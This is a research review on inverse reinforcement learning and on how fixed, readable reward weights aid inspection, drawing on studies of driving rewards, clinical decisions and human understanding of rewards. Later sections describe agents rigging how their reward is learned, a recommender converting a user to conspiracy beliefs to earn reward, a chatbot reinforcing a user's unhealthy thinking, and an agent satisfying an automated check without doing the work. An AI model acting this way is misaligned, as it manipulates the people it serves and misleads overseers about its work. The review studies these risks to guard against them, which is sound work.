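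*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) considers two kinds of hidden factor at once. In its example, airline staff set ticket prices using knowledge of seasonal demand that the data do not contain. Fluctuating operating costs, which the staff do not know when they decide, also change the final prices, so each recorded price is the price the staff intended plus some noise.

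The noise also affects what happens next, so traces of it remain in the recent history. A network that learns to predict prices from the full history will partly learn to predict the noise. Shao and colleagues avoid this by using older history as an instrument, meaning a variable that is related to the current situation but not to the current noise. If the noise at one step is independent of the noise k steps earlier, then given only the history up to k steps ago, the current noise averages zero and

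average recorded action = average intended action

The algorithm first learns to generate the most recent k steps from the older history, then trains a policy on these generated histories. The history also contains clues to what the expert knew, such as a run of high prices, which suggests a busy season.

The proven upper limit on how far the policy can fall short of the expert grows with the square of the number of steps. Part of the limit depends on how much of the expert's private information cannot be inferred from the history, and more data would not remove that part.

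In tests on the ticket example and three simulated robots, each method learned from 40 demonstrations of 500 steps. Shao and colleagues' method performed best overall, while simple imitation did little better than random choice at setting ticket prices. But when the noise lasted 20 steps, their method did about as well on tickets as a method that ignored the staff's private knowledge, because history from 20 steps earlier contained little information about current demand.

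The method works only if the noise is added to the intended action and the analyst knows a limit on how long the noise lasts, which the data generally cannot confirm. Shao and colleagues warn that it is unsuitable for some settings, especially healthcare, where hidden factors typically act non-linearly. It also learns only a policy, not reward weights, so it could not correct the weights of −0.25 and −0.75 in the frailty example.

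### Measuring how much might be missing

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much unrecorded information it would take to make the expert's choices look optimal. In one example, doctors use treatment A for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for the rest. If nobody recorded blood pressure, ordinary IRL would suggest that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. It is equally plausible that the doctors were right and had information the analyst lacks. Because the data fit both explanations, Benac and colleagues choose to trust the doctors.

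Their method has two stages. It first runs ordinary IRL to find one reward for all patients. It then freezes that reward and gives each patient's course of treatment its own small adjustments:

reward = shared reward + this course's adjustments near the current situation

A penalty keeps the adjustments small, so they appear mainly where the shared reward cannot explain the treatment. The sum of the adjustments' absolute sizes, averaged over all courses, measures the missing information.

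Benac and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, simulated chemotherapy for a brain tumour, and real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. The navigation accuracies below cover only the areas where hidden information affected the route.

| Task and available information | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Actions matched with adjustments | Size of adjustments |
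|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden fact, one choice | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, one hidden fact, two choices | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two hidden facts, two choices | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy, all but one measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Chemotherapy, time and two measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Chemotherapy, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
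| Intensive care, all recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The clearest results come from navigation, where the adjustments roughly doubled in size when there were two hidden facts, but not when a single hidden fact affected two choices. In intensive care, adding measurements that did little to predict treatment hardly changed their size, while adding all the measurements more than halved it. The method can also show where information is missing. In the chemotherapy simulation, when the analyst knew only the time, ordinary IRL made most of its errors around months 3, 9 and 22, and the largest adjustments appeared near those points.

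The higher accuracies show how well the method describes past decisions, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform on new patients, because it fits each course's adjustments to the treatments given in that course. Benac and colleagues report roughly 90 per cent in intensive care, against 50 to 60 per cent for the strongest earlier methods on the same task, but the comparison favours their method because it has separate adjustments for every patient.

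We also can't infer from the figure of 5.63 how much the intensive-care doctors saw that the records omit. Some of the adjustments may reflect mistakes. Others may reflect differences in priorities, since an analyst would also need to adjust the reward for a patient whose doctor cared about different things.

### What an averaged weight means

Counterfactual IRL depends on constant weights because it compares policies by their total for each component. Suppose one policy gives discounted tumour volumes of 0.4 and then 0.18, and another gives 0.18 and then 0.4. Both total 0.58. If the tumour weight is −0.7 at the first visit and −0.3 at the second, the first policy scores −0.33 and the second −0.25, so policies with the same totals can have different values.

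Priorities can also change between patients. Suppose every patient is like the one in the first example. The aggressive doctor from that example, with weights of −0.7 and −0.3, treats them all until the weights switch to −0.3 and −0.7, then always waits.

An analyst who combines equal numbers of patients from the two periods sees half of them treated. Constant weights can explain this only if treating and waiting are equally good, which for these patients happens at a tumour weight of 4/7, or about 0.57. The average of the two true weights is 0.5. The inferred weight implies that the doctor was undecided about every patient, but the doctor always had a clear preference. If more of the patients came from the first period, the inferred weights would favour treatment, so the result depends partly on how many patients the doctor saw in each period.

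Some changes in an expert's priorities don't affect the expert's choices. The doctor who always follows policy B could move from a tumour weight of 0.35 to 0.55 and still choose B every time. A constant weight would then predict the doctor's choices perfectly but miss the change in priorities.

### Letting the weights move

Much of the work on changing weights concerns animals. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the weights drift smoothly. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes their model as a weighted combination of a few "goal maps", each of which assigns a reward to every location. The weights can change as an animal becomes tired, full or curious. A thirsty animal might put a large weight on a map that rewards reaching water, and that weight would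 fall as it drinks. Their model predicted animal behaviour better than earlier methods. The 2023 paper instead models the reward as switching abruptly from one goal to another.

*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to freely moving mice. Its method breaks behaviour into recurring patterns and can then calculate changing reward weights from them. But the calculation is practical only with a limited set of separate situations, so the paper checks the recovered rewards only in experiments of that kind.

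Good predictions are weak evidence for changing weights, because a flexible enough reward can explain anything. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula for maximum-entropy behaviour:

reward at step t = log(probability of the action) + νₜ(s) − γ × E[νₜ₊₁(s′)]

Here ν (nu) can be any function of the situation and the step, as long as it is zero at the end. The last two terms are the potential-based shaping described earlier, except that the potential can now differ at every step. In a grid with 25 squares and 50 steps, this leaves 1,250 numbers free. Setting them all to zero gives a reward equal to the log of the action's probability, which means that the expert likes doing whatever the expert does. If the reward can change freely, a reward of this kind can explain any behaviour in which every action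 has some chance, so no observation could count against the explanation.

Shehab and colleagues therefore add assumptions. One is that the reward changes as rarely as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each period until no constant reward can explain the behaviour, then starts a new period. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes when the policy is known exactly. With recorded behaviour, it needs a great deal of data. They tested it on ten random rewards in a 25-square grid, each with five true changes:

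| Recorded journeys | Average number of changes found | Agreement with the true periods (1 = perfect, 0 = chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

By comparison, the antibiotics study had 6,631 patients. A method with a few named components would need far fewer journeys than this one, which estimates behaviour separately for every square at every step. But the algorithm never found more changes than there were, and it found fewer when it had less data. A study that finds no change in a small set of records therefore provides little evidence that the priorities were constant.

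The goals in this test also changed at the same steps in every journey. This is like a doctor who, in every course of treatment, aims to shrink the tumour early on and to keep the patient comfortable later. A doctor whose views change over a career doesn't repeat the pattern, because each month of the career happens only once.

The second assumption is that the changing reward combines only a few components, which the method has to discover. Shehab and colleagues tested the method on an agent whose weights on reaching home and reaching water drifted over time. Many combinations of components and weights give the same reward, so the researchers aligned the recovered components with the true ones before comparing them. The recovered components and weights then resembled the true ones, but an analyst studying real behaviour could not do this alignment because the true components would be unknown.

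A fairer test is whether the recovered reward predicts behaviour in a new environment. Shehab and colleagues changed the grid by adding barriers in one case and squares that are hard to leave in the other. They then calculated how probable the agent's true behaviour was under each method's policy. These log-likelihoods are better when they are closer to zero:

| Source of the policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
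|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Shehab and colleagues' changing reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Ashwood and colleagues' drifting weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The constant reward did worse than reusing the old policy in both grids, so averaging over changing priorities removed the main advantage of learning a reward. But letting the weights change was not enough to solve the problem. Ashwood and colleagues' method assumes the same kind of drift that the researchers used to generate the weights, yet it did worse than the constant reward in the grid with barriers.

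Hospital records are unlikely to support such flexible models. A simpler approach is to divide the records at a date chosen in advance, such as when a new guideline was published, and infer a range of weights for each period. Each range will be wider because it uses fewer patients. If the ranges still do not overlap, the doctors' priorities or the information they had may have changed. A new bedside test whose results were never recorded could shift the inferred weights, just as frailty did.

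## What does keeping the weights fixed let people inspect?

Doctors' priorities may drift, but an engineer can hold an agent's reward weights constant while it trains. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Anyone can read the trade-offs before training starts.
2. Every checkpoint (a copy of the agent saved during training) comes from training on the same objective.
3. If two checkpoints behave differently, a change of weights cannot be the reason.
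4. A new set of weights is a deliberate decision that leaves a record.

All four concern reward transparency, not objective transparency.

### How well the four steps hold

People can interpret constant weights only if someone publishes them with everything else that defines the reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a drive. For the other nine, the researchers had to write to the teams involved for the missing details.

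Published weights may also be the last of many sets. For eight publications, researchers explained how they had designed the rewards, and in every case they had adjusted the weights or components by hand until the agent learned to drive acceptably. Someone who sees only the final weights can't tell which behaviour the engineers were trying to correct. Knox and colleagues warn that this kind of tuning may suit one learning algorithm and one length of training, with unknown effects elsewhere.

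The second step needs more than constant weights. In the tumour simulation described earlier, tumour volume was divided by 50, so a weight of −0.7 came to −0.014 per raw unit. Suppose the training code instead divides by the largest volume in recent courses of treatment, and that maximum falls to 25 as the agent improves. The settings file still shows −0.7, but the weight per raw unit is now −0.028, so the agent is training on a different trade-off. The same can happen if a team retrains the forecasting model that supplies the components. To keep the objective constant, engineers have to freeze the scales, the forecasts and the discount factor too.

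If they do, the third step follows from the formula for a policy's value, w · μ. With w constant, only a change in μ, the policy's feature expectations, can change the value. For example, an early checkpoint might treat at both visits and a later one wait at both, like the two policies in the first worked example. At constant weights of −0.7 and −0.3, the value falls from −0.75 to −1.08, and the engineer can see that the agent has got worse. If the weights had changed to −0.3 and −0.7 between the checkpoints, the reported value would have risen to −0.63, and the agent would have appeared to improve. Constant weights rule out a change in the weights as the explanation for a change in behaviour, but further practice, different patients and random exploration remain possible explanations.

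The fourth step depends on the organisation. An engineer can change a "constant" between training runs without telling anyone, so the team has a record of the change only if it keeps every version of the settings. Even then, someone who reads that the side-effect weight went from −0.3 to −0.5 can't tell from that why it changed.

### Checking a reward before anyone trains on it

The first step has the best practical support, because people can use arithmetic to find serious faults in a written reward. Knox and colleagues propose eight checks, two of which compare whole journeys.

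Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driving reward gives +1 for each kilometre of progress and −3 for a collision. A car that stays parked earns 0. A car that crashes halfway through a 10 km journey earns 5 − 3 = +2, so crashing scores higher than staying parked. Knox and colleagues could make this comparison for nine published rewards, and seven of them scored the crash higher.

A collision penalty of −20 passes this check, since the crash now earns −15. The next check finds how much risk the reward tolerates. Let p be the probability of a successful journey at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

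value of parking = p × value of success + (1 − p) × value of crashing

0 = 10p − 15(1 − p), so p = 0.6

Knox and colleagues convert this probability into a distance, counting half a journey for the drive that ends in a crash:

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × journey length = (1.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 20

Under this reward, a car that crashes once every 21 km scores higher than one that is never driven. For a reward this simple, the break-even distance between crashes is the collision penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. A designer who will accept no more than one collision in 500,000 km therefore needs a penalty of −500,000.

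None of the nine published rewards required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would still have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.)

These calculations leave out discounting. Knox and colleagues consider that correct for tasks with a definite end, but nearly all the papers used discounting in training, and it can reverse the result. Suppose the car travels at 60 km/h, the program takes one step per second, and γ = 0.99. A crash halfway is 300 steps away, so at the start of the journey the penalty of −20 counts for only −20 × 0.99³⁰⁰, or about −0.98. The discounted reward for the first 5 km is about +1.58. The journey that ends in a crash is now worth about +0.60, which is once again more than parking. An inspector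 who knew every weight exactly but not the discount factor or time step could approve this reward by mistake.

People can also check for missing or overlapping components. A reward with no component for passengers' comfort does not penalise harsh braking. If a collision penalty includes repair costs and a separate component also penalises them, the reward counts the same damage twice, and neither weight alone shows the full penalty for a crash.

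Knox and colleagues also looked for rewards that encourage a particular way of driving, when a reward should measure only the results. They were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used such rewards. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.

This kind of inspection depends on someone thinking of the right comparison. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the eight checks as a manual approach and calls for automatic methods, arguing that it is impractical to verify by hand whether a reward accidentally encourages bad behaviour in a domain as complex as driving.

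### Editing one term of a learned reward

People can also inspect a reward by changing part of it and seeing what happens. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024) uses maximum-entropy IRL to learn rewards that fit on a few lines. The method starts with many candidate components, made from products of up to three of the robot's measurements. It keeps those that best predict how probable each of the expert's trajectories is, then learns their weights. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the reward had 12 parameters, compared with 609 in the neural networks that rival methods used.

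Much of the HalfCheetah formula multiplies forward speed, as the researchers would expect for a robot whose true reward was for moving forward. They doubled the coefficient on speed in one test and halved it in another:

| Coefficient on forward speed | Average speed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| As learned | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Doubled | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Both changes went in the expected direction, so the formula gave a person some control over the robot. But doubling the coefficient raised the average speed by only about 40 per cent, and the variation in speed was larger than the difference between the averages. From the formula alone, a reader could have predicted the direction of the change in behaviour but not its size.

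A short formula is also easy to misread. Baimukashev and colleagues say that a negative coefficient on one joint's rotation speed matches the true reward's penalty on effort. But the full term is −0.06 × rotation speed × forward speed. When the robot is running forward faster than average, this term penalises rotation in one direction and rewards it in the other, whereas a penalty on effort would apply to both. The researchers tested the method only in simulation, with programs as the experts.

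### Four ways to manage the weights

People can inspect weights even if they change. The table compares what an inspector can check under four arrangements, assuming the team publishes the scales and keeps complete logs.

| Arrangement | Before training | After training | What stays hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | Every weight | That the weights never changed | The designer's reasons |
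| Learned, then frozen | Every weight, and the data and assumptions behind it | That the weights never changed | Which of the weights that fit the data are the expert's |
| Changed by a published rule | The rule, and sometimes every future weight | That each logged weight follows from the rule | How much each period of training shaped the final agent |
| Changed by a learned controller | Any limits on the weights, and the controller's own objective | Which weights the controller chose, and when | Why it chose them, and how much each period mattered |

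Keeping learned weights fixed does not correct errors in them. The incorrect weights of −0.25 and −0.75 in the frailty example would be as easy to read as the doctor's real ones.

Weights that change by a published rule can be almost as open to inspection as constant weights. Knox and colleagues suggest such a rule for driving, in which the collision penalty starts small and grows to its true value as the agent improves. A heavy penalty from the start may teach an unskilled agent to stay parked. They treat the true reward as part of the task's definition, which should not change with the agent's skill, and the lighter penalty as a temporary training aid.

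Suppose the penalty starts at −2 and grows by 1 every 1,000 journeys until it reaches −20. An inspector can calculate before training that it will be −12 after 10,000 journeys. They can also see that for the first 3,000 journeys crashing halfway earns more reward than staying parked, and warn against using any checkpoint from that period. If the penalty instead grew whenever the agent's crash rate fell below some threshold, the rule would be just as public, but nobody could know the weights until training was under way.

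With a learned controller, the inspector can't predict the weights at all, but can still check some things if the weights have limits. Suppose the reward per kilometre must stay between 0.5 and 1, and the collision penalty between −10 and −20. The most favourable combination for a crash is +1 and −10, which gives 5 − 10 = −5 for the journey that crashes halfway. Staying parked therefore scores better whichever permitted weights the controller chooses. Because a linear reward changes in proportion to each weight, if one journey scores better than another at every combination of minimum and maximum weights, it scores better for all permitted weights, as long as the weights stay the same within a journey.

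Keeping the weights constant may not add anything to a full log. If the log includes the weights, the components and the checkpoints, an inspector can rescore every checkpoint with the original weights and find that the agent's score had fallen from −0.75 to −1.08, whatever the reported total was. The inspector can also use the log to find the problem with the tumour scale, which constant weights hide.

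But a log is available only afterwards, so it can't help a regulator or a patients' group that wants to object before training. Constant weights also spare the inspector a question that a log may not answer, which is whether the final agent still has habits it learned under earlier weights. A schedule that depends only on the training step gives the first of these advantages but not the second. A great deal of the benefit of fixed weights therefore comes from deciding them in advance, and less from the fact that they never move. (How much performance an agent loses when its weights cannot respond to training is a question about cost and not about inspection.)

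### Should a written reward have the last word?

Researchers who value explicit rewards often do not want to rely on them alone. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) discusses agents built on language models. Developers usually train such models on people's comparisons of their outputs, which leaves the underlying values implicit. They could instead write a moral reward directly, such as a penalty for betraying a partner who has just cooperated. Tennant and colleagues consider this approach transparent and cheap, since training can run automatically, but also simple, inflexible and unable to adapt to different users' needs. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* (2023) places popular techniques at two extremes, with values either fully hard-coded or entirely learned, and argues for mixtures of the two.

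In a position paper, Tennant and colleagues propose combining predefined rewards with learned reward models, so that an agent can respect a user's moral preferences on a transparent foundation. That foundation is informative only if people can also see the limits on the learned rewards. Suppose the predefined part gives −3 for deceiving someone, while the learned part can give anything from −5 to +5. If the learned part gives +5 for a deception, the total is +2, so the agent can still earn reward by deceiving people despite the published penalty. If the learned part could never exceed +2, the total for deception would always be negative.

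Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, want to keep learned rewards but separate them from the agent. They argue that the usual IRL methods, which find a new policy for each guess at the reward, tie the reward to one agent, making it hard for engineers to correct or reuse. Their alternative learns from the expert's data without training an agent. It scores each situation by its similarity to those in the data, and an adjustable function turns the score into a reward.

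People and programs then repeatedly improve this reward. Automated testers search for situations that the reward scores wrongly. An expert reviews groups of similar faults and corrects them, and each correction must pass further tests before it is added to the reward. In the paper's three-dimensional toy example, the first version wrongly gives a high reward in one region, and a correction removes the error.

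Because the team stores every version of the reward, it can ask after a failure whether the reward was wrong or the agent optimised a good reward badly. This is the main benefit of the fourth step in the argument for fixed weights, but here version control provides it, because the reward keeps changing.

The proposal gives up some readability. Malomgré and Simoens note that simple models, which compare a situation with stored examples, are easy to edit but often generalise poorly, while deep networks generalise well but are hard to edit safely. An inspector can test such a network on thousands of situations, but may find no list of trade-offs to read. The inspector also can't tell from resemblance to an expert's data what the expert was trading off. The paper, which appeared in a conference track for new ideas, presents more of a plan than a tested system.

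*Inverse Reward Design* treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that designers test a reward in the situations they have thought of. If two rewards lead to the same behaviour in those situations, the designer's choice of one over the other tells us little. The method assumes that

probability of the written weights ∝ exp(β × w* · φ̃)

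where w* is the list of weights the designer really wants, and φ̃ is the average total of each component that an agent would collect in the training environment if it followed the written weights. The number β expresses confidence in the designer. From this formula, the agent works out a probability distribution over the intended weights, and then chooses the plan with the best worst case.

Suppose a hospital sets weights of −0.7 on the tumour and −0.3 on side effects when no available drug damages the kidneys. A new drug leaves the tumour at 0.3 and side effects at 0.3 but causes kidney damage of 0.8. The old drug leaves them at 0.4 and 0.6 and does not harm the kidneys. If the agent takes the reward literally, the new drug scores −0.30 and the old one −0.46, so it prescribes the new drug. But the designer's tests could not reveal anything about kidneys, so any weight on kidney damage from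 −1 to +1 is consistent with them. If the agent assumes the worst case, a weight of −1, the new drug scores −0.30 − 0.80 = −1.10, and the agent keeps to the old one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot whose designer had considered dirt, grass and a target but had forgotten about lava, which covered 5 per cent of the test maps. The robot that treated its reward as evidence avoided lava much more reliably than one that took the reward literally, even when no sensor reading identified lava. The problem was harder when the designer defined the reward with a program that sorted terrain into the three familiar types, because the program could classify lava as the target.

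This caution would also make the agent avoid something new and good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that agents will need to ask the designer further questions. The method also makes the published weights less informative. An auditor who read only the weights, −0.7 and −0.3, would wrongly predict that the agent would prescribe the new drug. To predict correctly, the auditor would also need to know the inferred distribution and the situations in which the designer had tested the reward.

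### When an agent can influence its own reward

A separate safety argument for fixed weights is that an agent still learning its reward while it acts may be able to affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Becoming a banker would earn a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the reward by choosing which parent to ask.

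Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. The child does this even though asking her is worse under both rewards.

They trained agents in a small grid version of this example, where each move costs 0.1. In one test both parents would answer "doctor". An agent that had asked nobody gave equal weight to the two careers, so it expected 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 from going straight to the banker's money, and it learned to avoid asking. By the correct reward it earned −0.1, but it could have earned 0.9 by going directly to the doctor's stethoscope.

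The proposed remedy is to make the reward depend on facts that the agent cannot change. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it has an incentive to write the reward itself. It has no such incentive if the reward was written an hour ago, or if the reward is what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on.

An agent cannot influence the decisions recorded in old hospital records, and so cannot influence weights inferred from them, because the doctors made those decisions before the agent existed. That protection would weaken if the hospital inferred new weights every year from doctors who worked alongside the agent and had begun to follow its advice. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs.

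The danger depends on how training assigns credit. Their agent learns its reward and pursues it within a single lifetime. If a rule or controller changes the weights only between courses of treatment, and the agent gets no reward for its effect on later courses, training gives it no direct incentive to influence the weights. Fixing the weights also doesn't remove other incentives to manipulate the reward. For example, an agent with a constant penalty on recorded side effects still gains if nurses stop recording them.

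People's preferences can also change, and an agent may gain by changing them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Bob, who does not want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories. The first one gives the system a reward of −100 but turns Bob into a believer, who values each later one at +100. Over three recommendations the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so a system that scores each recommendation by Bob's preferences at the time gains by converting him.

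Freezing the reward at Bob's original preferences removes this incentive. But if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, the system still earns reward for showing them to him, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns its reward from a user who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may then encourage those patterns, although he might have come to question them.

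Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that in many situations the best action is to do nothing. A team could limit how long an error lasts by freezing the weights during each training run and having people revise them between runs and record their reasons. A deployed agent could still influence the people who make the revisions, so they would need some evidence the agent had not influenced, such as the decisions of doctors who had never used it.

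## Do readable weights tell you what the trained agent will do?

Fixed weights show what an agent earns reward for. To predict the agent's behaviour, a reader must also know how much each reward component can vary, work out which behaviour would earn the most reward, and have some reason to think training produced that behaviour. Any of these steps can fail even when the published weights are accurate.

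### Nominal and effective weights

The nominal weight of a component is the number in the formula. Its effective weight is how much the component can change the total reward, which also depends on how much the component varies. Suppose a hospital gives tumour volume and side effects equal weights of −0.5. Across the available treatments, tumour volume ranges from 0 to 1, but side effects range only from 0.30 to 0.34. Tumour volume can therefore change the reward by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and side effects can change it by 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, so the effective weights are 25 to 1. The agent will choose the treatment with the worst side effects whenever that treatment leaves the tumour more than 0.04 smaller than any other treatment would.

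Normalisation puts the components on a common scale. Here the engineer could subtract 0.30 from the side effects and divide the result by 0.04, so that they also run from 0 to 1. Equal weights would then mean that going from the mildest side effects to the worst counts as much as going from the smallest tumour to the largest. This makes the weights easier to compare, but it also changes the trade-off. A difference in side effects that patients would barely notice could outweigh a large difference in tumour size, so someone still has to decide whether the new trade-off is right.

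The result also depends on the data used to calculate the range, as with the tumour scale that shifted while the agent trained. Here, a single severe reaction that raised the maximum to 1.30 would widen the range to 1 and undo the normalisation.

Even components on a common scale can have very different effective weights. Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE-DS*, built a test environment for language-model agents that do data-science tasks, such as predicting which customers will leave a bank. The reward for each attempt is roughly

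reward = 0.55 × performance + 0.15 × planning + 0.30 × code quality − penalties

All three components are normalised. The researchers compared seven workflows, or ways of organising the agents' work, with 480 attempts each. The table shows each component's lowest and highest average contribution to the reward across these workflows.

| Component | Nominal weight | Lowest average contribution | Highest average contribution | Difference |
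|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.55 | 0.414 | 0.514 | 0.100 |
| Planning | 0.15 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.036 |
| Code quality | 0.30 | 0.274 | 0.282 | 0.008 |

Code quality has twice the nominal weight of planning, but planning did more than four times as much to separate the workflows. Every workflow earned nearly full marks for code quality, which left little room for differences. (Code quality may have varied more between individual attempts.)

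The penalties also mattered, though the three weights don't show them. In the workflow that produced the best models, the three contributions add up to 0.91, but the final reward averaged 0.60. This gap, which presumably comes mostly from penalties, varied between workflows by 0.09, almost as much as the performance term did.

A team could publish effective weights alongside the nominal ones, but it would have to say which policies and patients the effective weights came from. A new drug with much worse side effects would change the effective weights even if nobody edited the reward.

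### Components with unclear meanings

Normalisation does not show what a component measures. Suppose a driving reward puts a weight of −0.4 on "aggressiveness", which a neural network scores from 0 to 1. A reader knows how much aggressiveness lowers the reward but not whether overtaking a cyclist counts as aggressive. Halving the weight would halve the component's influence without clarifying what counts as aggressive. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) uses aggressiveness as its example of a component that is hard to define.

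GRACE-DS gives code quality a fixed weight of 0.30 in the reward and scores it as the average of many automatic checks. The set of active checks changes as the work progresses, so the weight of each check changes too. Each check has a weight of 0.03 when ten are active and 0.015 when twenty are active.

Tsymbalov and colleagues hide the details of these checks from the agents. An agent that knew them might count the missing values in a dataset to satisfy a check, then do nothing about them. Publishing a reward in full could create the same problem, since an agent built on a language model may be able to read it.

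### How well do people understand rewards?

Even a reader who knows what every component means has to work out which behaviour earns the most reward. For example, Lee, Admoni and Simmons used a simulated delivery robot with weights in the proportions −3 for crossing mud, +3.5 for recharging and −1 for each step. Taking four extra steps to recharge reduces the total reward (3.5 − 4 = −0.5), but increases it if the detour also avoids a patch of mud (3.5 + 3 − 4 = 2.5). To predict the robot's route, a person has to compare whole routes, and the number of routes grows quickly with the size of the map.

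Several studies have tested how well people understand rewards. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, pointed out that researchers had no comprehensive way to measure this understanding. Some earlier studies had asked participants whether explanations were helpful, but a person can find an explanation helpful and still misunderstand the reward.

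In later experiments, reported in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) compared many types of explanation for rewards of different complexity. When rewards had more components, people understood them less well and found the task more demanding. Direct information about the reward was effective at every level of complexity, which is good evidence for publishing weights, but full or nearly full information also increased people's workload. Simplified versions of the reward worked better than every other approach except direct information, and reduced the workload when the reward was complex.

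*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023) expresses the choice of a simplified version as a formula to maximise:

I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

X stands for the components, Y for the reward, and Z for the groups that replace the components in the explanation. I measures how much knowing one variable tells us about another. The first term favours groups that predict the reward well, and the second penalises detail, so a larger β gives a simpler explanation.

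For example, four situations with rewards of −0.9, −0.8, −0.2 and −0.1 could be put into two groups with average rewards of −0.85 and −0.15. A reader then has half as many numbers to remember and is never wrong by more than 0.05. But the summary doesn't help in choosing between two situations in the same group.

Another experiment, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 participants on their understanding of an agent in a simple strategy game. Some saw highlights of what the agent was focusing on, some saw bars showing how much of each type of reward it expected, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only those who saw both did significantly better than those who saw neither. The bars resemble the breakdown an inspector gets by splitting a weighted reward into its components, so that breakdown may not be enough by itself. But the groups averaged only 31 people, so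 the study could have missed a modest benefit.

### Demonstrations that contradict expectations

People can also learn about a reward by watching an agent that follows it. Lee, Admoni and Simmons choose demonstrations that contradict what the viewer probably expects. Suppose a viewer sees the delivery robot take two extra steps to avoid mud. The viewer now knows that crossing mud lowers the reward, and might expect the robot to take four extra steps if necessary. But crossing the mud lowers the reward by 3 and four extra steps lower it by 4, so the robot drives through. After both demonstrations, the viewer can tell that the penalty for crossing mud is between the penalties for two and four extra steps.

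The method repeats four steps:

1. Sample sets of weights that the viewer might still believe.
2. Work out which route the viewer would expect under each set.
3. Find the demonstration that would rule out the most remaining weights when the viewer compares it with the expected routes.
4. Show it and update the estimate of what the viewer believes.

The standard method compares each demonstration with routes that differ from it by one action. Some of these are routes nobody would expect, such as going around one patch of mud and then driving through the next.

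The researchers recruited 216 people online and excluded four from the analysis. They told participants what the components were but not their weights. In each of three simulated tasks, participants watched five or seven demonstrations, then tried to predict the robot's best route in six new settings. They were right in 86 per cent of easy tests, 71 per cent of medium ones and 40 per cent of hard ones.

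Choosing demonstrations by the viewer's expectations raised scores on hard tests from 37 to 44 per cent but lowered them on easy tests from 90 to 83 per cent. The overall difference was not significant, and participants found these demonstrations more tiring to learn from. In theory, both sets of demonstrations narrowed the possible weights by the same amount, so people's understanding depended on how they received the information as well as how much they received.

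People failed most of the hard tests even though these tasks had only three components and the robot always chose the behaviour with the highest reward. They might have done better if they had also seen the weights. Lee, Admoni and Simmons cite an earlier study suggesting that people understand a robot better when they see demonstrations together with a numerical reward. An organisation that publishes weights could therefore also publish examples of the resulting behaviour, including some that would surprise readers.

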